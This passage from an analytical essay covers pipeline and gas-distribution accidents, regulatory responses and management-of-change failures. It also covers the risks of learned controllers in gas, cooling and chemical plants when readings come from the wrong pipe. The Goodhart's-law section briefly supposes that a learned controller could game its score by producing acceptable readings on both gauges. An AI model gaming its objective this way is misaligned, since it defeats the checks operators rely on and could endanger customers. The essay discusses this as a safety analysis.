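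The Main Pass spill off Louisiana in November 2023 was far larger, at about 1.1 million gallons of oil. A fitting on an 18-inch pipeline lost its seal after the seabed moved. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *NTSB says company failed to shut down oil pipeline* (2025), the operator noticed pressure changes at about 6:45 pm, and the company took nearly 13 hours to shut the line down.

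The NTSB's *Third Coast Infrastructure LLC Crude Oil Release* gives a shorter interval of more than 11 hours, during which the SCADA system indicated a leak but did not alert the operator. The two figures probably count from different moments. The agency named the failed seal as the probable cause. It also found that the control room's response had made the spill larger, because the operator was unsure whether the SCADA data were accurate. It compared the case with Marshall and San Pedro Bay. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the NTSB estimated the damage at $30 million and said faster action could have made the spill much smaller.

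| Accident | What staff thought | Delay before the final stop or discovery | Oil released (gallons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Rapids, 1991 | Column separation and instrument error | More than 1 hour | 1.7 million |
| Marshall, 2010 | Column separation | More than 17 hours | 843,444 |
| San Pedro Bay, 2021 | Excess water and lost communications | About 14 hours | About 24,700 |
| Main Pass, 2023 | Data might be inaccurate | 11 to 13 hours | 1.1 million |

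Main Pass also shows a limit of the argument, because equipment can't act on a conflict between signals until someone defines what counts as one. The line had no leak alarm that could have triggered an automatic shutdown. The readings were on the screen, but no program compared them against a threshold. The company, Third Coast, has since added a leak alarm with a tolerance based on the line's past flow, and is installing leak-detection software.

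In January 2026 PHMSA proposed a record fine against the company, partly for failing to establish proper emergency procedures. Bill Caram of the Pipeline Safety Trust told EnergyCapital that the fine was less than 3% of the company's estimated annual earnings, and argued that breaking the rules has to cost more than following them. If fines are too small to change how companies run their control rooms, that strengthens the case for equipment that does not depend on their diligence.

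### What the NTSB and the valve rules ask for

The NTSB has documented the problem more thoroughly than anyone, but it has mostly proposed remedies other than automatic shutdown. In 2005 it studied 13 oil and liquid-fuel pipeline accidents from 1992 to 2004 and found that control-room staff had been slow to recognise the leak in ten of them. It called for leak-detection software on every such line, regular reviews of alarms, and training with simulated leaks. After Marshall it made 19 new recommendations, including training control-room staff as teams, testing the skills of everyone who takes part in decisions, and keeping leak detection accurate during starts and stops. It did not recommend that a line stop without a person's decision, either then or in its six recommendations after San Pedro Bay.

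The NTSB went further for gas pipelines after one burst in San Bruno, California, in 2010. PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the flow because workers had to drive to the valves and close them by hand. The NTSB asked PHMSA to require automatic or remote-controlled valves on gas transmission lines in populated areas. PG&E had considered such valves in 2006, but according to an internal memorandum, they would do little for safety because most of the damage from a rupture happens in the first 30 seconds. This may be true of the explosion, but the fire at San Bruno burned for much longer.

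PHMSA's 2022 valve rule partly follows that recommendation. It requires valves that can close automatically or by remote control, or an equivalent, on most new and entirely replaced gas and hazardous liquid transmission lines at least 6 inches in diameter. The company must close them within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture. But the company may choose remote control, which leaves the decision to a person, and most older pipelines do not have to add valves.

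When the 30 minutes start matters more than how long they last. The rule requires written procedures for deciding whether the signs of a possible rupture are real, but the time limit for closing the valves begins only once the company has decided that they are. At Marshall, Enbridge began closing its valves a minute after the telephone call, so it would have met the limit even though the pipe had burst more than 17 hours earlier. An automatic shutdown would need a clock that starts when the signals first conflict, as the clock in Enbridge's ten-minute rule did.

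In 2012, PHMSA proposed a penalty of nearly $3.7 million against Enbridge for 24 probable violations, three of which concerned its failure to stop the line when the alarms came in. This makes stopping a legal duty, but the duty still falls on people who may believe that nothing is leaking.

### False stops and pressure surges

The usual objection is that automatic shutdown would stop healthy pipelines too often. In 2010, Enbridge staff called the leak analysts about alarms 1.6 to 4.2 times per 12-hour shift, across all the lines the control room ran. If each of those alarms had stopped a pipeline, the company would have had 1,200 to 3,100 stops a year, nearly all unnecessary. If a false stop cost $1 million in delayed deliveries and inspections, the annual cost would be at least $1.2 billion, more than the Marshall cleanup had cost by 2012.

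The figures for Line 6B alone are very different. In the year before the rupture, staff attributed three of its leak alarms to column separation, and the older records contain none. At the same assumed price per stop, three false stops a year would cost $3 million. Automatic shutdown would pay for itself if it prevented one spill as costly as Marshall about every 250 years. It may make sense on a line where alarms are rare but be useless on one where they come every day. It also gives the company a reason to fix whatever causes the false alarms, instead of leaving staff to explain them.

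Restarting is harder to automate than stopping. To close a real vapour pocket, the company has to pump in more oil than comes out, and that same imbalance triggers the leak alarm. If the alarm stopped the pumps every time, a line with column separation could never restart.

An automatic shutdown could limit the volume of oil pumped instead of the pumping time. A mile of Line 6B holds about 187,000 gallons, so the roughly 325,000 gallons that went missing during the first restart would have filled 1.7 miles of empty pipe. A program could let the operator add as much oil as the company knows it has drained, plus a margin, and then stop the pumps if the pressure has not recovered.

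Stopping a pipeline also puts stress on it. A long column of moving oil has a great deal of momentum, and closing a valve in front of it sends a wave of high pressure back up the pipe. If the flow stops at once, the rise in pressure is

*Δp = ρwv*

where *ρ* is the density of the liquid, *w* is the speed of the pressure wave and *v* is the speed of the flow. At its 2010 rate, oil moved through Line 6B at about 1.2 metres per second. With a density of 900 kilograms per cubic metre and a wave speed of 1,000 metres per second, the rise is about 150 psi. The highest pressure at Marshall just before the rupture was 486 psig, so a sudden stop could have added nearly a third.

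Engineers can avoid most of this by stopping the pumps first and closing the valves slowly. The surge is smaller if a valve takes longer to close than the pressure wave takes to travel to the far end of the section and back. On a 75-mile section, like the one Enbridge isolated that evening, the round trip takes about four minutes. Four minutes of pumping at full flow is about 33,000 gallons, which is small compared with what the restarts released.

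Frequent stops damage a pipeline gradually. Line 6B failed because of fatigue cracks, which grow as the pressure rises and falls, and every stop and start adds another pressure cycle. The pipe ruptured during a planned shutdown, less than a minute after the operator raised the pressure downstream, although the NTSB found that the pressure was within its normal range. An automatic system that stopped an old pipeline several times a week might help cause a leak.

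### Services that cannot simply stop

An oil pipeline is the easiest case for automatic shutdown because it has a good safe state, the condition equipment goes into when its readings cannot be trusted. With the pumps off and the valves closed, the oil stays where it is and customers draw on their tanks. Enbridge had planned to shut down Line 6B this way for ten hours for scheduling reasons alone.

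Gas customers have no tanks to draw on when their district loses its supply. Workers then have to visit every building twice, first to shut off the gas and later to relight the appliances. In January 2019, more than 7,000 customers on Aquidneck Island, Rhode Island, lost their gas after the supply pressure fell too low, and it took about a week to restore service to all of them. If each visit takes 20 minutes, visiting 7,000 homes twice takes nearly 4,700 hours, or almost five days for 100 people working ten hours a day.

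A false shutdown of a gas network in January can endanger people by leaving them without heat. Automatic shutdown can still be justified, because too much pressure is far more dangerous than too little, as the Merrimack Valley explosions showed. But a conflict between two gauges is not enough reason to close every valve. A company would do better to shut one station and let neighbouring stations carry the load, provided it has enough stations and some confidence about which one is at fault.

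Losing pressure in a drinking water system is itself a hazard. Water mains leak, and normally the pressure inside pushes clean water out through the cracks. If a main lies 5 feet below the water table, the groundwater presses inward at about 2.2 psi. Once the pressure in the main drops below that, dirty water flows in. US water companies generally try to keep at least 20 psi everywhere in the system, and they often tell customers to boil their water after pressure falls below that level. A loss of pressure also leaves firefighters without water from the hydrants.

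After the San Pedro Bay spill, Beta used the same effect on purpose. It ran the pumps on shore to pull a vacuum in the pipeline, so that seawater entered through the crack and no more oil came out. In a cracked water main, a vacuum would have contaminated the water.

Stopping the pumps abruptly makes this worse because it sends a wave of low pressure down the main. The formula for the surge also gives the size of this drop, which can reach about 145 psi for water moving at 1 metre per second, more than the pressure in most city mains. The drop is smaller in real networks, but the pressure at some points can still fall below that of the groundwater within seconds, even if the pumps restart at once.

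Companies can sometimes build a safe state into a service that does not naturally have one. A water tank 140 feet above a neighbourhood supplies it at about 60 psi by gravity, with no pumps, controller or gauge. In a town with such a tank, a program that detects a problem with its readings can slow the pumps gently to a stop, and people have until the tank runs low to find the fault. Where pumps feed the mains directly, they have to keep running, so the fallback might be a fixed speed that engineers chose beforehand, with a relief valve to release any excess pressure.

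## The case that the organisation failed, not the controller

Some engineers and safety researchers blame the organisation for the wrong reading. In their view, somebody changed the pipes, and nobody told the people relying on the reading or updated the equipment that used it. Checks on readings, limits on valves, human judgement and automatic shutdown all deal with a reading that has already gone wrong. These engineers and researchers would instead improve planning and records, and they think a cleverer controller would make little difference.

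The NTSB came close to this view in its Merrimack Valley investigation. It gave the probable cause as Columbia Gas's "weak engineering management", which did not adequately plan, review, sequence or oversee the project. It listed the district's inadequate overpressure protection only as a contributing factor.

### What the project files show

The field engineer who planned the South Union Street work had about a year's experience when Columbia Gas gave him the project in 2015. According to the NTSB, he relied largely on the company's geographic information system (GIS), an electronic map of its pipes, and also had drawings of the regulator stations. Neither included the sensing lines. Their locations were in six other sets of records:

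| Record | Where the company kept it | Who updated it |
|---|---|---|
| Critical valve book | Lawrence office | Engineering department |
| Sketches of past work, by street | Lawrence office | Several departments |
| Maps older than the GIS | Lawrence office | Nobody |
| Files on completed projects | Lawrence office | Construction and close-out staff |
| Electronic copies of those files | Company database | Close-out staff |
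| Regulator books | Technicians' vehicles | Measurement and Regulation department |

The Measurement and Regulation department maintained the regulators and their sensing lines, but its own staff had trouble finding the lines. A supervisor told investigators that only the newest stations had drawings of them. When colleagues asked for help marking lines at older stations, he said, "We can't really help them because we don't know where they are." Technicians also kept old record books they were no longer supposed to have, which the supervisor had sometimes found more current than the new drawings.

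The company checked its plans in a "constructability review", which is meant to find conflicts and omissions before work begins. Staff signed the project's review forms in March 2016 and January 2017, and signed the second form again in December 2017. The form required signatures from the engineering and construction departments but made the measurement department's optional, and nobody from that department signed. Three levels of engineering managers also approved the project, but they told investigators they had not evaluated each step.

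The three rounds of signatures could all miss the same omission, because every reviewer was looking at a plan that left out the sensing lines, and the department responsible for those lines took no part. Two regulators with their sensing lines on one main can fail together in the same way. If the reviews had been independent, each with a 70% chance of catching an omission, all three would have missed it less than 3% of the time.

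Some people knew that the lines had to move. On 16 October 2016, the construction leader emailed the measurement department that his crew was working near the station and would be "eventually moving the static lines to the new outlet piping" ("static lines" are sensing lines). Nobody turned this into a work order. The employee who received the email had left the company by the time of the accident, and the construction leader signed the later reviews without objecting that the step was missing.

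A contract inspector later swore that he and the construction leader had agreed to discuss the move in more detail once the project was further along. The field engineer swore that he had asked the measurement department about sensing lines and had understood that engineering didn't have to do anything else.

NiSource, the parent company, partly blamed the city's suspension of the work. Nearly all the project's staff had changed by 2018, and the 2016 staff had not passed on what they knew. The NTSB concluded that the delay made no difference, because the same work order would have caused the same overpressure two years earlier. That is true of the work order as written, but the only safeguard was what staff remembered about the lines, and in 2016 somebody who knew about them might have stopped the job.

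NiSource had also described the hazard in its 2015 notice, issued after the near miss in Frankfort. But it set the notice's 25-foot limit to cover a station's own equipment, so the precautions did not apply to the work at Salem Street. The field engineer had completed training on the notice, but he told investigators that his plans typically did not address sensing lines unless the project replaced a station or its vault.

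### Plans that only look like control

Jan Hayes and Andrew Hopkins, sociologists of industrial accidents, make a broader version of the argument in *Nightmare Pipeline Failures*, their book on San Bruno and Marshall. They blame "fantasy planning", in which a company's elaborate plans "serve as statements that the hazard is under control" without controlling it (quoted in SafetyAtWorkBlog's review, *New book on pipeline safety has OHS lessons for all*, 2015). They add that both companies seemed to think complying with the regulations was enough to protect the public.

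Those who blame the organisation find their clearest example in PG&E's management of its older pipelines. *Integrity Management and Fantasy Planning* (Hayes, 2014) describes algorithms and graphs that purported to show falling risk but had only a tenuous connection to the actual danger. The company cut expensive inspections to fit the budget. It repaired small failures and then forgot them, so its engineers learned little. The risk score was also a proxy measurement, and managers relied on it much as the pressure regulators at Winthrop Avenue relied on the pressure in an abandoned main.

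Hayes and Hopkins also argue that PG&E, as a regulated utility, could not increase its profit by charging customers more, so it had to cut costs, including maintenance. They reject the idea that such accidents are "black swans", rare events that nobody could have predicted. According to the bookseller's description in Angus & Robertson's *Fantasy Planning, Black Swans And Integrity Management* (2015), they argue that foreseeing major accidents is the job of a risk analyst.

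The electrical fault at the Milpitas Terminal fits the same pattern. Sumwalt (2012), a presentation by an NTSB board member, repeats the agency's findings that PG&E had planned the electrical work poorly and had inadequate procedures for clearing such work. CPUC (2012) lists an outdated drawing and outdated operating instructions for the terminal among PG&E's record-keeping problems.

### Management of change

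Chemical plants have a standard procedure for this problem, called management of change. It goes back to the 1974 explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, which killed 28 people. The staff had taken out a damaged reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe that nobody had properly designed. Kletz (2003), in *The Management of Organisational Change*, writes that the explosion drew the industry's attention to the need to control plant modifications. Companies took decades longer to see that changes in staff and organisation need the same scrutiny.

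The procedure starts before anyone touches the equipment, when whoever wants the change describes it in writing. Engineers list what else depends on the part that will change, and every department responsible for something on that list has to approve the plan. The company then updates its drawings and instructions, tells the people who use them, and checks the finished work against the drawings before putting the equipment into service.

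The change at Salem Street was the abandonment of the cast-iron main. The key question would have been what else used that pipe, and a correct answer would have included the two sensing lines at Winthrop Avenue. The measurement department would then have had to sign off. The work package would have had an extra step, in which a technician moved the lines to the plastic main and tested them, and the crew could not have closed the bypass valves until that was done. Staff turnover during the delay would also have counted as a change and prompted a formal handover.

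The NTSB found that NiSource did not use management of change for maintenance and construction. A talk listed by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers traces the accident's root cause to a failure of this procedure. NiSource has since adopted a written template for tie-in plans and a procedure for handing over a project when its staff change.

PHMSA has a management-of-change rule for gas transmission lines, but not for the local distribution systems that serve homes. The distribution rule it proposed after the accident would add one. According to ITS Training, companies should also expect to need records of each station's layout, set points and sensing lines.

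The advisory committee's discussion in May 2026 centred on which changes the procedure should cover. ITS Training sums up the worry about covering too many as "if everything is significant, then nothing is significant". NiSource's 25-foot limit shows the opposite danger, of covering too few. A better test than distance would be whether the work changes which pipes are connected to each other, since such a change made the reading wrong in Lawrence.

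Erin Kurilla of the American Public Gas Association expects PHMSA to publish the rule in the second quarter of 2027, later than the agency's own schedule, and thinks the provisions on records and management of change may not take effect until about January 2028.

### Telling a model that the pipes have changed

A learned controller also assumes a particular pipe layout. If it was trained on a simulation of the network, its rule for moving the valves reflects the connections in that simulation. When a crew changes the real pipes, the simulation and the rule stay the same until somebody updates them. Ordinary software can have the same problem, as Enbridge's leak-detection software did with the cut-off transmitters at Niles.

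Even a careful company would accumulate errors. Columbia Gas aimed to replace 58 miles of pipe in 2018, equal to about 40 projects the size of South Union Street, which was to replace 7,595 feet. If each project made 12 changes to the layout and 99% of them reached the model, about five changes a year would be missing from it. After three years, the model would contain about 15 errors in unknown places.

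The person who makes a change should be responsible for reporting it, but the timing depends on the change. A technician who moves a sensor should update the model before the controller uses the reading again. Someone who closes a valve for a repair has to report both the closing and the reopening, because people easily forget temporary changes. An abandoned main has to be in the model before the crew arrives, so the engineer who plans the job should enter it. The company can enforce this by withholding permission to start the job, or to close the work order, until someone has made the entry.

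An up-to-date simulation would also let the engineer try the job in advance. If someone had simulated the cut at Salem Street with the sensing lines on the cast-iron main, they would have seen the pressure in the district rise sharply. But a simulation built from Columbia Gas's GIS would probably have shown the job as safe. The GIS did not include sensing lines, and a modeller would naturally have assumed that each regulator measured the pressure in the pipe it fed.

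A report of a change may never reach the controller, so the company needs a default that does not depend on one. Opening a work order could automatically suspend the learned controller at every station connected to the affected pipe, however far away. The ordinary regulators that take over may take their readings from the same wrong pipe, so each station would also need a technician standing by or a cap on the valve opening. The learned controller could resume after a technician had changed the pressure slightly at the affected pipe and seen the right reading move.

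Some changes will never have a work order. To catch them, the company could make its approval of each station's layout expire after three months unless a technician repeats the test. A district with 14 stations would need 56 tests a year, or about one a week.

AI might be more useful in the planning office than at the valve. A language model with access to the company's email and work packages could have pointed out that no work order existed for a step mentioned in the 2016 message. It could not have used the books in the technicians' vehicles unless somebody had scanned them.

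### Procedures that had already failed

The main weakness of this view is that Columbia Gas already had procedures. The gas industry had known of the hazard since El Paso in 1977, and NiSource's staff had it in writing from 2015. There had been other warnings. In Pittsburgh in 2013, a crew working for a NiSource subsidiary did not monitor the pressure during a tie-in, and it rose to 2 psig three times in a pipe limited to 1 psig. Massachusetts fined Columbia Gas $75,000 over an overpressure in Taunton in February 2016, partly for poor records. A management-of-change form may add little if people sign it without checking each step.

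The same doubt applies to the NTSB's call for a licensed professional engineer to approve and stamp the plans for gas projects. Massachusetts made this a legal requirement within four months of the accident, and the NTSB asked 34 other states to remove their exemptions. A stamp makes one named person answerable for the plan, which gives that person a good reason to read it closely. But the head of field engineering for Lawrence already held a licence when he signed off the project, and an engineer can still stamp a drawing that leaves out the sensing lines.

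Supporters reply that a company also needs a safety management system, which requires it to check whether its procedures work. The NTSB called for a pipeline version after Marshall, and the American Petroleum Institute (API) published one in 2015 as Recommended Practice 1173. Its 2014 draft, *Pipeline Safety Management System Requirements*, includes the cycle "plan, do, check, act", in which the last step is to correct what went wrong. Under such a system, somebody at NiSource should have responded to the near miss in Frankfort by asking whether a 25-foot rule covered every way of losing a sensing line.

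The NTSB's safety alert *Pipeline Safety Management Systems* (2024) states that a fully implemented safety management system could have prevented the Merrimack Valley accident. This claim depends mostly on the words "fully implemented", since a company that properly plans, reviews and oversees every project would be unlikely to make the mistake. NiSource had begun adopting the API system in Virginia in 2015 but had not yet brought it to Massachusetts, so the accident is weak evidence either way about how well such a system works in practice.

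Problems continued at Columbia Gas after Massachusetts ordered it to adopt the API system in November 2018. According to the Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities, inspectors who watched the company check and map its sensing lines in early 2019 found that it had not followed its own procedures. In September 2019, a water department's contractor turned a valve on an abandoned gas main in Lawrence and caused a serious leak. Columbia Gas had run a new plastic main through the old pipe but had not disabled the valve, although its procedures required it to. The company then checked 4,892 abandoned service lines and found that about 921 (19%) needed further work. It was still introducing the API system at the time, so these failures are better evidence that habits change slowly than that the system cannot work.

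Adoption is voluntary in most of the country. LaMont (2025), a presentation on PHMSA's work, reports that the leaders of 289 gas distribution companies have committed to such a system. Those companies run 86% of the distribution mileage but make up only about a fifth of the roughly 1,500 distribution companies. PHMSA told Congress in 2024 that the least developed parts were safety assurance and management review, which are meant to check whether the rest is working. A company weak in both may have little more than the plans and forms that Columbia Gas had in 2018.

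Outside assessors can do some of that checking. The Northeast Gas Association (2025) reports that 20 companies, accounting for about 24% of the barrel-miles on US hazardous liquid pipelines, have taken part in third-party assessments of their systems. API will use lessons from these assessments in the second edition of its document, and it has to revise, extend or reaffirm the current edition by 2027. An assessor who reads only the paperwork could miss a sensing line that isn't on any of the drawings, so some of the assessment has to take place at the stations.

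## Whether learned controllers in utilities share the weakness

The regulators at Winthrop Avenue worked by springs, diaphragms and gas pressure, and each responded to a single reading. A learned controller may use dozens of readings and revise its rule every day, so its supporters can fairly argue that an accident with the older equipment proves little about it. Sceptics reply that any controller, whether its rule was designed or learned, needs readings that still describe the plant.

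Learned controllers already set gas pressures, cool buildings and run part of a chemical plant. In the gas and cooling systems, the program sends set points to the older controllers instead of replacing them, so the installation is still vulnerable to wrong measurements and may gain a new weakness.

### Where learned controllers act today

The closest case to the Merrimack Valley is at SGN, which supplies gas to 5.8 million homes in Scotland and southern England. Its staff have traditionally adjusted regulators by hand, at most a few times a year, so the pressure has to be high enough for the coldest morning of the season. For the rest of the season it is higher than customers need, which makes old mains leak more gas. Software from Utonomy, a British company, predicts demand and changes the set points during the day. The Energy Networks Association, a trade body, says the software uses the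 next day's weather forecast and chooses a separate set point for each regulator.

SGN's *Smart gas grid trial delivers significant cut in methane emissions* (2025) reports a six-month trial in five areas of southern England. Average regulator pressures fell by up to 31%, and pressure never dropped below the legal minimum. SGN's *Innovation Annual Summary 2025/26* (2026) adds that machine learning now sets pressures autonomously in the larger networks of Basingstoke and Newbury. Wales & West Utilities' *Smart pressure control* describes trials of Utonomy's equipment to make room in the network for biomethane, which producers struggle to inject when demand is low and pressure is already high.

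A US patent application, *Computing device, pressure control station, system and methods for controlling fluid pressure* (2025), describes how such a system can work. A small motor at each station changes the regulator's set point by moving the stop that adjusts its pilot. The regulator then holds that set point as usual.

Cooling systems have used learned controllers for longer. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, reported that a program from Google and its research company DeepMind was directly controlling the cooling of several Google data centres, with energy savings of about 30%. An earlier version had only made recommendations, but staff found carrying them out by hand too much work. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the method to a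 university campus and a building with shops and flats. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to favour those that score well, in this case by using less energy.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the system may only predict the results of actions and choose among them. The distinction does not matter here, since the system's predictions came from data either way.

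| Installation | What the program senses | What it may change | What takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas district, as in the patent application | Pressure at the stations and at far points of the network, plus weather forecasts | Each regulator's set point | A stored seasonal schedule, if instructions do not arrive |
| Google data centres, 2018 | Thousands of sensors, every five minutes | Settings of the cooling equipment | The site's ordinary rules |
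| Campus and commercial building, 2022 | 50 readings, every five minutes | 12 settings, including which machines run | The building's ordinary rules, if no action is safe |

In Japan, a learned controller runs a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by boiling, at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant. Yokogawa (2022), which developed the controller with a Japanese university, reported a first test of 35 days. After almost a year of further testing, Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials would formally adopt it. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* says the controller remains in use. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, the column purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber, and changes in temperature or the incoming mixture can affect the product. This part of the plant had been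 difficult to automate, so the fallback is probably a person.

A water company could use the same arrangement. A program would choose pump speeds from tank levels and mains pressures, or chemical doses from measurements of the water, and the existing controls would apply them. If a tank's level gauge froze at half full, the program could overfill or drain the tank, and that reading would show no sign of trouble.

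Most of the fallbacks in the table respond to a missing message, an unsafe action or a person's decision to step in. A plausible reading from the wrong pipe might not trigger any of them. The seasonal schedule does not remove the danger either, because the regulator keeps its old sensing line.

The patent application does include a safeguard for a loss of power, the fault that opened the valves at Milpitas. When the station's electronics stop holding a relay open, the relay connects an emergency motor to its own battery.

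### The old regulator and the new program

If a program of this kind had been setting the pressures at Winthrop Avenue in 2018, the cut would still have driven the regulators fully open, whatever set points the program had sent. The program's gauges elsewhere would have shown the overpressure. But the program in the patent application plans up to a day or more ahead and reviews the results afterwards, whereas the fires in El Paso started within minutes. The Merrimack Valley precedent applies directly to this arrangement because the same kind of regulator still controls the valve.

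The program also has readings of its own to lose. Gas pressure is usually lowest at the far ends of a network, so companies put pressure recorders there. The patent application estimates demand from the difference between two pressures:

*d = G − L*

Here *G* is the pressure leaving the station and *L* is the pressure at the far recorder. When customers use more gas, the gas loses more pressure on the way, so *d* increases. The patent application calls *d* a "demand proxy".

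To see what happens when a crew cuts off the recorder, suppose that demand is the same every day and that the recorder must show at least *m*. A simple version of the program would set the next day's station pressure to

*G*<sub>next</sub> *= m + d = m + G − L*

While the recorder is on a live main, *G − L* is the true pressure loss between the station and the recorder, and the program sets exactly the pressure needed. If the recorder is on an abandoned main, *L* is zero and the rule becomes *G*<sub>next</sub> *= G + m*. The station pressure then rises by *m* every day, without limit. This is the same runaway as the regulator's, but it takes days instead of minutes.

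A second recorder slows the runaway but may not stop it. British companies measure gas pressure in millibars (1 mbar is about 0.4 inches of water column). Suppose the minimum is 20 mbar and the gas normally loses 5 mbar on the way to recorder A and 8 mbar on the way to B, so the station needs to supply 28 mbar. The program in the patent application averages the recorders when it calculates *d*. If A's reading drops to zero, the average loss appears to jump from 6.5 to 18 mbar, so the program calculates a much larger loss at B too and raises the station pressure to 42 mbar. Over the next two days the pressure rises to 51 and then 56 mbar, and it finally settles at about 65 mbar, more than twice the 28 mbar needed.

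A limit at the station would stop this climb. The patent application includes a permitted pressure range and a maximum change in set point, but in some versions these are targets that improve the program's score, so the program could miss them to meet others. If the station itself enforces a maximum of 50 mbar, the error cannot double the pressure, and staff have several days to notice it.

A recorder can also fail in the opposite direction. If A were the only recorder and froze at 25 mbar, the simple rule would lower the station pressure by 5 mbar a day, and customers could lose their gas supply. The old seasonal settings provided a margin against this because they were higher than needed most of the time. A program that saves gas by removing the excess pressure also removes some of that margin.

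### Goodhart's law and a severed reading

Writers on AI safety often discuss proxy measurements under the name of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its popular form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". One example is reward hacking, in which a learned program finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, apply the law's name to cases where optimising for a better score causes the relationship between the goal and the proxy to collapse.

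That did not happen at Winthrop Avenue, where the cut would have separated the reading from the customers' pressure even if somebody had locked the regulators in position. One can distinguish the two failures by asking whether the proxy would have gone wrong with the controller switched off. If so, an outside change has disconnected the proxy from what it was meant to measure, and the controller then acts on the faulty reading.

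The first four rows below follow the categories in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The gas examples are hypothetical.

| Failure | How it might look in a gas district | Suitable defence |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional: choosing the best score also selects for errors | The program picks a pressure schedule because its model underestimates the demand | Penalise uncertain predictions |
| Extremal: optimisation leads to conditions where the old relationship no longer holds | The program lowers the pressure below anything in its records | Stay within the range of the data |
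| Causal: the controller's own action breaks the relationship | Staff used to raise pressure when the far ends ran low, so the program learns that high station pressure goes with low pressure there | Vary the set point on purpose and learn from the result |
| Adversarial: somebody with other aims breaks the relationship | An intruder falsifies a gauge | Secure the instruments and their data links |
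| Severed proxy: an unrelated change disconnects the reading | A crew abandons the main that a gauge is on | Compare gauges on different pipes, recheck after work, limit the valve independently |

The regressional kind can be large when a program compares many options. The cooling program that Luo and colleagues describe scored about 100,000 possible actions every five minutes. Suppose that all of them would use the same amount of energy and that each prediction is typically off by 1%, independently of the others. The best-looking action would then appear to use about 4.4% less energy than it would. In practice the errors are substantially correlated, which makes the effect smaller. Luo and colleagues countered it by training several neural networks and lowering the scores of actions on which the networks' predictions differed.

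This defence does little about a severed proxy. All the networks receive the same readings, so an ordinary-looking reading from the wrong pipe can lead them to agree on a wrong answer. Weaker optimisation doesn't help much either, since the regulators at Winthrop Avenue only had to hold the pressure at 12 inches of water column. A second gauge on another pipe would have helped there, but a program that games its score may learn to produce acceptable readings on both gauges.

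*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves a result relevant to both failures. The harm from optimising a measure depends critically on how often the gap between the measure and the true goal is extremely large. If very large gaps are common enough, optimising the measure can make the true result worse. The proof does not model a crew cutting a pipe, but a similar concern applies to a gauge that is accurate to within half an inch for years and then, one afternoon, is wrong by the whole pressure in the main. Its average error over those years would still be very small.

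Deliberately falsified readings resemble a severed proxy because somebody other than the controller breaks the link between the measurement and what it is supposed to measure. But an intruder can choose values that will pass the checks, for instance by replaying yesterday's normal readings, while an abandoned main just loses pressure. A controller that copes with readings from an abandoned main may therefore still fail when an intruder falsifies them.

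### One reading or many

The best argument for learned controllers is that they can use relationships between readings that nobody has time to write down. In the example with two recorders, no level of demand could produce a loss of 28 mbar on the way to A and only 8 mbar on the way to B, because the two losses normally rise and fall together. With five recorders and one unknown level of demand, a program can make four such comparisons at any moment. The patent application suggests comparing simulated pressures with observed ones to check that the program works properly.

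The same system can also erase the evidence when it retrains. The patent application allows the program to use the latest measurements to recalculate how strongly each recorder responds to demand. If it does so while A is on an abandoned main, it may calculate that A has become very sensitive to demand, and the mismatch will shrink. Retraining is useful when customers change their habits or the company lays a new pipe, but the program needs some way to distinguish a change in the network from a change in what a gauge is connected to. A work order may be the only evidence of the latter.

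A learned controller may also come to depend on one reading even though it receives several, because doing so gives the best results in normal operation. Suppose a program estimates the customers' pressure from two gauges with independent errors. Gauge 1 is typically off by 0.1 inches of water column and gauge 2 by 0.5 inches. The most accurate weighted average gives gauge 1 a weight of

0.5² / (0.1² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.96

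and gauge 2 the remaining 0.04. A program that learns from normal data would arrive at about these weights, and it would be right to, as long as both gauges were on live pipes.

If a crew cuts off the main that gauge 1 is on and its reading falls to zero, the estimate is about 4% of the true pressure, because the second gauge, though still correct, has almost no effect on it. A controller with a 12-inch set point would keep opening the valve until the customers' pressure reached 312 inches, or 26 times normal. The valve in the earlier model of a gas district cannot supply that much, so it would open fully.

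The learned model in the cooling project had a similar problem. Luo and colleagues began with less than a year of records from the ordinary rule-based controller, which rarely varied many of its settings. The model often ignored the settings and predicted the results from the sensor readings alone. Its predictions were still accurate on those records, so the usual measure of error did not reveal the problem. But a controller has to predict the effects of its own actions, and this one performed worse as a result.

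The engineers addressed this by testing the model's response to each input. In one test, they raised and lowered the chillers' set point in the model's input by half a degree from 42°F, and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change they expected. They also divided the network into separate parts for different predictions, and its responses then matched their expectations much better. A gas company could use the same method to test how much a learned controller relies on each gauge, by changing one reading at a time and seeing how far the valve moves.

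Training with artificial faults should reduce the dependence. If gauge 1 sometimes reads zero during training, a flexible program can learn to stop using it when the two gauges differ widely. But if only gauge 1 ever fails in training, the program may learn to always rely on gauge 2, and it would then fail when a crew cuts off the other main. The training has to include faults in every gauge, and in several at once if they share a pipe.

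Real operating data will rarely contain the fault that matters. Suppose a station's sensing lines end up on an abandoned main once in 10,000 years of operation. A trial at 100 stations would have to run for a century, on average, to record one case. The Energy Networks Association acknowledges a milder form of this problem in the British gas project. It says the fault-detection trial has to cover enough of the network for detectable faults to occur during the trial.

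DNV, a company that checks the safety of industrial systems, is the project's independent assessor. DNV's *Data-driven algorithms optimize gas pressure, detect faults, and enable low-carbon injection* says the company's work includes chairing a formal hazard study of the field trials. In OGN's *Digital trust will ‘unlock’ millions in stranded energy innovation capital*, an interviewer asked DNV's Graham Faiz how the project's models could stay safe when their training data lacked abnormal conditions. Faiz replied that a program can learn what normal data look like and flag departures from them without having seen the fault before. People can then check whether a flagged departure is a real fault and retrain the model.

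DNV sells this kind of assurance, but the answer is reasonable for faults that change the readings. It does not cover the two years before the Merrimack Valley accident, when the sensing lines were on the main that the crew would abandon and every gauge read normally.

### Trials with imperfect sensors

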